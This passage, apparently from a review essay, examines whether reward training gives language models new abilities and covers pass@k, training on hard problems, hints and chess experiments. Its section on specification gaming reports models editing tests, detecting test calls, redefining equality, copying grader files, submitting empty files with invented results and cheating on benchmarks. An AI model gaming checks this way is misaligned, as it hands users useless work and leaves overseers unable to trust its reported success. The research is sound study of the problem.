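Rewarding a model on short problems can make a longer problem solvable by making each step more reliable. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate to 70% per step, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Making each step a little more than twice as reliable therefore makes a complete solution about 70 times as likely.

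| Success rate per step | Solved in 1 attempt | At least once in 8 | At least once in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 2% | 27% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 22% | 98% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 77% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In training with groups of eight answers, about three-quarters of groups would contain a rewarded answer to the problem, up from about one in 50.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial systems of calculation that models were unlikely to have seen. In one, based loosely on the Enigma cipher machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters, position by position, starting again at A after Z. Adding B, B, C to A, C, Z gives B, D, B. The other systems used coded directions along a line, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. Llama,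 Qwen and Gemma models practised only single operations during reward training. The researchers then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations.

Researchers looked at the problems that a starting model had failed 128 times in a row. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these in at least one of eight attempts, and their average success rate on the solved problems was about 60%. The success rate on a whole chain of operations also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The verifier had judged only single operations, so the reward gave no information about how to solve a chain.

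Some of the gain may have come from the models learning how to present an answer. Only an exact match in the required format counted as correct, and the average reward started near zero and rose steeply. The Llama and Gemma models improved a lot on operations they had been bad at, but became worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models lost much less. The algorithm maximises the average reward, so training can weaken one skill if it improves another by more.

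Multiplying the step probabilities assumes that a model can combine the steps. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, argue that reward training can teach this skill, so that a model that knows the functions f(x) and g(x) learns to work out f(g(x)). That would be a stronger result than making each step more reliable. More reliable steps are enough to explain success on chains of steps if it rises only as fast as the product of the step probabilities, but if it rises faster, the model has probably learned something about combining them.

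### How many failures make a problem unreachable

The starting models would probably have solved some of the problems that seemed to require a new ability if they had been given more attempts. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, its chance of solving a five-step problem at least once rises from 27% in 128 attempts to 92% in 1,024.

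Judging a model by a single answer is even more misleading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reward training. The starting model solved all 29 when the researchers drew 64 answers to each problem. They concluded that short training runs mostly taught the model to format its answers, while longer ones also modestly improved its reasoning.

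The result in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) is harder to explain this way. The paper's test problems involved rewriting expressions, and the usual step-by-step solutions exceeded the token limit. On the hardest problems, the starting model produced almost no complete solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it could reliably solve them within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers improved it faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off, while reward training kept improving it until the end of the run.

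To fit within the limit, the model had to find shortcuts. A correct final answer does not prove that a shortcut is valid, because an invalid one can give the right result by chance. But if the shortcuts are valid, the model has learned to do something it could almost never do before, without anyone showing it how.

### Training for longer

Many of the runs that left pass@k flat or falling lasted only a few hundred steps. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that longer, carefully controlled reward training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. NVIDIA describes a successor, ProRL v2, which trains for more than 3,000 steps on tasks from five domains.

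Long training can make a model's answers too uniform to learn from, and ProRL v2 counters this in several ways. It lets the probability of a rare token rise further in a single update. It also replaces the reference model periodically, as the DeepSeek-AI team did.

Longer training gives a model more chances to find a rare solution. Meanwhile, rewards on other problems may make the necessary steps more reliable.

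More steps can also make a model worse. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that pass@128 fell during prolonged training, mainly because the model could no longer solve problems it had been able to solve earlier. The choice of training problems made a large difference. Training for 512 steps on easy problems lowered pass@128 by between 1.8 and 4.7 percentage points in three tests. When the model trained only on hard problems, it solved a steadily growing share of the problems the starting model could not. It also lost the ability to solve some easy problems, which lowered its score on a single attempt.

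A model's pass@128 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. If it gains ten problems and loses fifteen, its total falls by five. That is a poor result for users, but the ten new problems are still evidence against a strict limit on what rewards can add.

### Staying with the hardest problems

Ordinary training often does little for the hardest problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) tracked OLMo 3 7B's performance on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 while it trained on other maths problems. Problems were classed as hard if the starting model failed them in all 32 attempts. The rest were split into a medium group, which the model solved 3.8% of the time, and an easy group, which it solved 22.7% of the time. By the end of training, the model did much better on the easy problems but still failed most of the hard ones in all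 32 attempts.

Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will be given more. To counter it, he proposes a training method called Never Give Up, which targets the hard problems. The model might already have been able to solve some of these with more attempts.

The AIME problems were used only for testing, so any improvement on them had to come from training on other problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that such transfer can be strong. A model trained on software repairs improved as much on repairs outside the training set as on those inside it. Most of the progress on a given problem came from rewards on other problems. But GRPO improved performance more on easy problems than on hard ones. Models trained with two methods that gave harder problems more weight solved more of the hard problems.

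This may help explain why a hard problem can stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of such jumps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 maths problems for ten updates, with eight attempts at each problem per update. They then went back to the point where the most problems had become solvable and repeated the training from there, changing only the random choices in sampling.

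In one version, 120 previously unsolved training problems became solvable within 64 attempts, while 116 solved ones became unsolvable. In the other, about 118 became solvable and 103 became unsolvable. Chance alone can produce many such changes. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so two tests of the unchanged model would disagree about half the time on whether it could solve the problem.

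A gradual improvement can also look sudden when researchers record only whether a model has solved a problem at all. But progress can really speed up after the first success, because GRPO provides no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

Zhu and colleagues found that, in its failed attempts, the model tended to be more uncertain near the beginning of its answers on problems it later solved, spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. It settled on one course earlier on problems that stayed unsolved. They measured this by dividing the average number of plausible next tokens in the first fifth of an answer by the average for the whole answer. For example, an average of about three plausible tokens early on and 1.5 overall would give a ratio of about 2.

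Their method, NAPO, uses this ratio when every answer in a group is wrong. The answer with the highest ratio gets an advantage of −1, the one with the lowest gets 0, and the others fall in between. This penalises the model most for answers where it had other options early on, which may lead it to try a different opening. The size of each penalty depends on the model's own uncertainty, since the verifier only marks every answer wrong.

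These are the shares of problems that each version of the model solved within 256 attempts:

| Problem set | Starting model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so NAPO's lead over the starting model is two problems in one year and four in the other. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether reward training can take a model beyond its starting point, the starting model did best. NAPO gave mixed results with a Llama model, and did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

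How the method distributes penalties seems to matter a great deal, and penalising every failure equally can do more harm than good. When Zhu and colleagues gave every failure in an all-failed group an advantage of −1, the resulting model scored 17 to 30 points lower than NAPO on these four sets.

### Using solutions from outside

A few correct solutions from another source can be enough to get training started. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a simulation where each hard problem involves four difficult decisions. The model starts with no preference for the right choice, but the same kinds of decision recur across problems. Plain GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. With sometimes unreliable explanations from an outside source during training, accuracy on hard problems reached 99.5% in a final test without hints.

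On average, the training algorithm accepted only about seven guided answers per run. Once the model had learned a decision from one of them, it could use that decision on other problems and earn rewards without guidance. The simulation made this easy by repeating the same decisions across problems, but real problems may have less in common.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested hints on 98 hard maths problems that a model had never solved in its sampled attempts. For each one, the researchers used the known solution to find a simpler problem that required part of the same reasoning, and put it in the prompt. The model then solved 78 of the original problems at least once, and its average accuracy across all 98 rose from 0% to 46.9%. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have had much of the necessary ability. But the prompt supplied a helpful simpler problem that the model had not found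 for itself.

Training can also use hints directly. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a model hints on problems it never solves, written either by a stronger model or by the model itself after it sees the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* describes POPE, a method that gives the model the beginning of a known solution to problems it has failed 128 times. On problems from HMMT 2025, a maths competition, POPE solved 37.8% on one attempt, compared with 31.0% for GRPO, and 67.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 63.8%. On AIME 2025, its lead was 3.5 points on one attempt and 1.2 points within 16. Much of the benefit on these tests therefore came from solving problems more reliably, though POPE also solved slightly more problems overall.

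Cai and colleagues report larger gains from a few worked solutions. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose ten problems of each kind, close to the limit of what the model could do, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20. They then used GRPO on a wider set of problems, chosen so that the model would succeed often enough to earn rewards. They repeated the process three times, measuring the model's abilities again at the start of each round.

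Across five models and three maths benchmarks, this training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts (counting a problem once for each model that failed it). After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved.

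The gains varied by model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 40.0% to 52.2% with the teacher's help but fell to 26.7% with plain reward training. With Qwen3-8B, plain reward training did slightly better than training with the teacher's help on two of the three benchmarks.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a model built for long reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length could explain this. If so, part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

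The results contradict the claim that a trained model can never solve problems its starting model can't reach, at least when reach means success within 256 attempts. They also fit premise 2, since plain rewards did little until the model had solutions to imitate. A defender of premise 1 could add that the improvement came from the teacher's solutions, which are training data.

That reply overstates the role of the data. The teacher gave each model about 60 solutions, all to training problems, so they did not include answers to the test problems that the models later solved. The solutions may have taught general habits, because the teacher was instructed to include checking and several approaches to each problem. Reward training could then have reinforced those habits wherever they worked. However, Cai and colleagues compared only the starting models, plain reward training and the full method.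 To separate the effect of the solutions from that of reward training, researchers would also need to test models that received the teacher's solutions without reward training.

All these forms of help start from a problem that someone has already solved, so they cannot directly provide the first solution to an open problem. A model might still learn skills from solved problems that help it with an unsolved one.

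### What pretraining predicts in chess

It is hard to tell what a reward adds to a language model trained on a vast, poorly documented collection of text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training chess models from scratch, with 5 million to 1 billion weights. The models first learned to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, in reward training, they attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if they found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

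The researchers ran reward training on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, starting from different points in their pretraining. They summarised the results in a formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, which measures how badly it predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation used for reward training, and C₀ a fixed reference amount of computation. The function f gives the expected score when C equals C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C. If g were 4 points, a hundredfold increase would add 8 points.

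Models with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after reward training. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 with little reward training and −0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The formula predicts success on a single attempt and applies only while scores are still well below their maximum.

The pattern also appeared outside chess. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight language model on mathematical text and tried reward training from 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Lower loss predicted higher scores after reward training, and more pretraining led to faster gains.

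Like the experiments by Mao and colleagues, this supports a weaker version of premise 1, but it does not imply that the reward adds nothing. A student's knowledge of algebra may predict their calculus results very well, but they still learn calculus in the course.

Shen and colleagues also examined how reward training changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. As with power sampling in language models, simple sharpening, which raises all the old probabilities to the same power, did not fully explain the change. It matched the new probabilities only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

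A model can still find a move that has a probability just under 5%, though that probability is low. In a position with 30 legal moves, picking at random would give each one a probability of 3.3%. A model that plays a move 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. A puzzle that needs three such moves is much harder, because the model will get all three right only about once in 8,000 attempts. Making each move more likely could make that puzzle solvable in practice, as with the five-step problems.

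Reward training also strengthened wrong moves, especially on harder puzzles. In these cases, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the wrong move the model already favoured became even more likely. Wrong moves earn no reward, so the increase probably comes from rewards on other puzzles. For example, if checking the king often works on easy puzzles, the model may start to do it in positions where it fails. When all the model's attempts at a hard puzzle fail, GRPO has no signal to correct the habit.

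In their written analysis, the models considered more alternative moves after reward training and suggested better ones, but they did not look further ahead and still had difficulty with lines longer than five moves. In the three largest of the four models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during reward training, while success on a single attempt kept rising. For those three, further pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reward training with the same amount of computation.

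## Specification gaming when the task is beyond the model

Reward training reinforces exploiting a loophole as readily as answering correctly if both earn the same reward. Correct answers will earn many of the rewards on a task the model can sometimes do, but if the model cannot do the task at all, exploiting a loophole may be the only behaviour that ever earns a reward.

Suppose a model solves an easy programming problem properly 9% of the time and passes the tests with a trick, such as copying the expected outputs into its program, another 1% of the time. The ideal update preserves that ratio, so after very strong training the model would solve the problem properly 90% of the time and use the trick 10% of the time. On a harder problem, the model might still pass with the trick 1% of the time but find a proper solution only once in 100,000 attempts. After the same training, it would use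 the trick 99.9% of the time, because proper solutions were so rare to begin with.

### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, worked out which rewards leave room for this. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. The proxy is gameable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

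J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but makes the result worse.

A proxy can be gameable even if it never scores a worse result above a better one. Suppose a test checks only whether a program works fully:

| Program | True reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Works fully | 3 | 1 |
| Has a small bug | 2 | 0 |
| Deletes the user's files | 0 | 0 |

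A model that always writes programs with a small bug has an average true reward of 2 and an average test score of 0. If training makes it write a working program half the time and a destructive one the other half, its average test score rises to 0.5 but its average true reward falls to 1.5. This happens because the test gives a program with a small bug the same score as a destructive one.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. If an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is ungameable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Two such functions that never conflict within a region of policies must rank all the policies in it identically. Considering only policies that already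 score well does not avoid the problem. But imperfect, ungameable proxies do exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies.

The theorem concerns whether gaming is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a gameable reward does not guarantee it. Their definition also counts harmless conflicts, where some behaviour has a low proxy score but a very high true reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. Whether a model games a reward in practice depends on which behaviours it can find.

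### How much a score can rise

Other results relate the score to how far training has moved the model from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit for cases where the scores of the starting model's answers are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve. The average score can then rise by at most

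σ × √(2 × KL)

where σ describes the spread of the starting scores. (For a bell curve, it is the standard deviation.) If σ is 10 points and the KL divergence is 2, the average can rise by at most 10 × √4 = 20 points. A rise of 40 points would need a KL divergence of at least 8, so doubling the gain means moving four times as far.

A better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, but the limit is looser if very high scores are more common than in a bell curve. A loophole that occasionally produces an enormous score could loosen the limit in this way.

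The simplest way to push up a score is best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which answers the user sees without changing the model's weights. Its distance from the starting model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. The table shows what this means for scores that follow a bell curve, with gains in standard deviations:

| Answers drawn | Largest KL divergence | Limit on the gain | Actual average gain |
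|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

Going from 100 answers to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 standard deviations. Beirami and colleagues also showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the true distance can be much smaller than the formula gives. In one of their examples, the distance stopped growing early because the highest-scoring answer was so rare that it took about 10,000 draws to find.

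The square-root law applies to any score, including one unrelated to ability. It also puts no limit on how far training can move a model, so the score can keep rising, only more slowly. The law therefore does not show that rewards soon have nothing left to add.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a proxy score rises. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used one reward model's scores, which they called "gold", in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on the gold scores and optimised language models against these imperfect proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

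Larger language models started out better and gained less, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. The penalty may therefore do little more than limit how far the model moves, which stopping training earlier would also do.

These experiments used 2022 models, but later work has found the same pattern and helped to explain it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports early gains in gold-rated quality that later reverse. Researchers can miss the reversal if they report only the best version of a model from each run.

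*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives how a flawed proxy affects the ideal update. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the verifier scores one of them a point too high. The ideal update makes the overrated answer exp(1/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the strength of the penalty. That factor is 2.7 when β is 1, 148 when β is 0.2 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. As the penalty weakens, small errors in the score increasingly determine which answers the model gives. Averaging several reward models cancels their independent errors but not the ones they share.

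Better data about what people want can postpone the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the KL divergence exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

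Their formula fitted their experiments closely, and they compare reward optimisation to picking the best item from a random collection. This is weaker evidence for sharpening than it seems, because they built sharpening into the method. Their theory treats each answer's quality as unrelated to that of any other, and their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Neither allows for a model that learns a step on one problem and uses it in a new solution to another.

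### Harder tasks and more gaming

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models game more as tasks get harder. The researchers gave five models three puzzles (Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle) and access to a simulated file system. One hidden file contained the solution, and another contained the game's code, which had a bug the model could exploit. Software recorded whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug. The researchers created five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the tower and shuffling the 15-puzzle more.

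For most models and puzzles, gaming became steadily more common as difficulty increased. Each rate is based on only ten games, so the figures are rough. Towers with more disks also take more moves, which may have given the models more time to look through the files.

Pressure in the prompt affected gaming much less than task difficulty did, as in the experiments on threats and accuracy. Telling models that losing would mean replacement had little effect overall, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed less under that threat. Forbidding hacks reduced gaming but did not end it. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, those that had looked up the solution once almost always did it again.

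Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar effect of difficulty in more realistic work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and misleading material, but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. These are the shares of runs in which some of the 13 models used a loophole:

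| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

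Many of these models could have done the work honestly. When Thaman closed the loopholes, gaming fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file the grader used that already listed the entries, and copied them in two calls. With that file removed, it searched the log. A model can therefore game a task it is able to do if the loophole is easier than the honest solution, which is more likely when the task is difficult.

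In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count in one test is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions if they conflicted with the tests, so a model can pass only by gaming the task.

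GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set of impossible software repairs and 54% in another, but only 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests after the researchers told them not to. Others wrote programs that counted how many times a test called them, so that they could give two different answers to the same input. A few redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

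The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how often models gamed the tests. On short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's gaming rate was as high as 92% with loosely worded prompts but fell to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software repairs, letting models flag a task for a human reduced gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A prompt can therefore change what a model does when it cannot succeed. A training reward that gives no credit for reporting a faulty task encourages the model to game the task instead.

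### The ability to game

Finding and using a loophole takes ability, and reward training seems to increase that ability. The weakest models therefore do not necessarily game the most, even though more tasks are beyond them.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from text prediction to reward training. In Thaman's benchmark, V3 used loopholes in 0.6% of standard runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four types of task. In one, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report how well it performed. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

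This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reward training. In every pair, the trained model gamed more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was largest on programming tasks, which were also part of the training.

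Some of the models gamed tests less before reward training because they were not good enough to do it. In one test, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The grader checked only the format of the answers, so a model could pass by inventing a summary for the empty file. Before reward training, some models had trouble getting far enough to try this.

The same study contains an apparent exception to the link between difficulty and gaming. Gaming was especially common on a set of easy programming problems that each had one incorrect test. To pass every test, a model had to solve the real problem and then add a special case for the incorrect test. On harder problems, a model may fail to solve the real problem and so never reach the special case. More difficulty can therefore reduce gaming when using the loophole still requires most of the work of solving the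 problem.

This complicates the claim that rewards produce gaming "but no new ability". Reading a grader, noticing what it fails to check and producing something that will pass are abilities, though not ones the designers wanted. These studies cannot show whether training created these abilities. The starting models might have found the same loopholes occasionally, given hundreds of attempts, in which case training only made an existing behaviour more common.

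### Whether stronger models game more

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models had a smaller gap between apparent and real success. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that used the same features together. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

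The gap also grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only part of the variation, since some short programs were also difficult.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but much of it looks like ordinary failure. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not work together. A programmer trying to build a proper database could make the same mistake. Deliberate tricks were rare, so stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because they write better software.

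Letting agents see tests that combined features helped only in some cases. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but grew by 25 points for a C compiler. A better reward can direct an agent towards work it can do, but it may not help much with work it still cannot do.

Rogero (2026) wrote *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review of the evidence, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He finds mixed results on whether more capable models game more often, but clear signs that their methods have become more sophisticated. Early systems found simple tricks by chance. For example, a simulated boat went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing a race. By 2026, agents that could not reach an answer one way were trying others. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub commands,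 their agents tried different ones. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

These findings are compatible. A stronger model can do more tasks as intended, so it needs loopholes less often. On the tasks that are still too hard, it can use loopholes that a weaker model would not find.

### What a rising score can hide

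A compiler example in *SpecBench* shows how optimisation can discard real ability. A search program repeatedly asked the coding agent Codex for new versions and favoured those that passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program instead chose a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

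The visible score rose from 53% to 97% as the software became useless. This was a search among programs and changed no weights, but a training reward based on the same tests would also have favoured the table.

A rising training score is therefore not evidence of rising ability. The model may have learned something new, become more consistent at what it could already do, or found a loophole. Hidden tests can help detect loopholes if developers do not also use them to choose between versions. To find out whether the model has learned something new, developers also need to check what the starting model could do with many attempts.

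Scores on even a well-known benchmark can be misleading. Rogero cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repair tasks. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

### Repairing a faulty reward

A faulty reward can also hold a model back and make its limits look lower than they are. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with the AI company Thinking Machines on a common office task: turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Human experts scored 92.96% on the BIRD benchmark, while the best specialised systems on its leaderboard had reached 82%.

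The researchers checked about 2,500 training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. Because the verifier compared the model's results with those of the reference query, it could reject a correct answer and reward a wrong one.

The reward also had two weaknesses that correct reference queries would not fix. First, a wrong query can return the right result by luck. If a question is about sales in 2024 and the test database contains no other year, a query that ignores the date will return the right total and receive the full reward, but it will fail as soon as someone adds sales from 2025. Second, each question came with background knowledge, such as how a company defines a term, but the reward did not measure whether the model had used it.

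Experts corrected the examples, and the researchers changed the reward to address both weaknesses. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in an earlier version of the project, the corrected data raised accuracy on a single answer by 8.2 to 13.9 percentage points with the same training algorithm. The later model exceeded the human score when it wrote 16 queries and chose one that gave the most common result. It was also more accurate than the general-purpose models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12–15% of their cost.

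In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, two of the same researchers, Zhu and Kang (2026), had already found that models trained on answers that really were wrong ended up 8–10% worse at maths than models trained on correct ones. Newer algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. Some earlier studies had suggested that, with better algorithms, models could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that a supposedly all-wrong set of training answers contained correct ones. Their results are compatible with the finding by Rahman and colleagues that Qwen models kept improving when much of the answer key was wrong, because a model can improve with a faulty reward and still end up well below what it would achieve with a good one.

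The comparison with human experts is less certain. The human score comes from the original benchmark, while the model's score comes from a version that experts had corrected, and people might also score differently on that version. The higher scores also do not show whether training gave the model a new ability or only improved one it already had.

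## Drawing many answers and choosing among them

A developer can solve more problems with a trained model, without changing its weights, by having it attempt each problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But roughly 297 of the 300 answers will be wrong, so someone or something has to pick out a correct one. Researchers use pass@k to measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct, and call the step of picking an answer selection.

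### How coverage grows

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% on one attempt to 56% within 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

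Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the repair problems with five attempts at each, for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt at each, for $51.

The older Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. This fits premise 1. Sampling did help on MATH, a set of competition questions, where a Pythia model with only 160 million weights went from solving 0.27% of the problems to 57%. Lucky guesses probably explain some of that rise, because many of the answers are small numbers.

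Guessing explains less of the results for larger models. The researchers read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school word problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Even on problems the model got right in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of the 15 they read were sound. Three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a simple curve. If c is the coverage after k attempts, then

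log c ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Over much of its range, this curve adds a similar number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts.

Coverage grows this slowly because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the same data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

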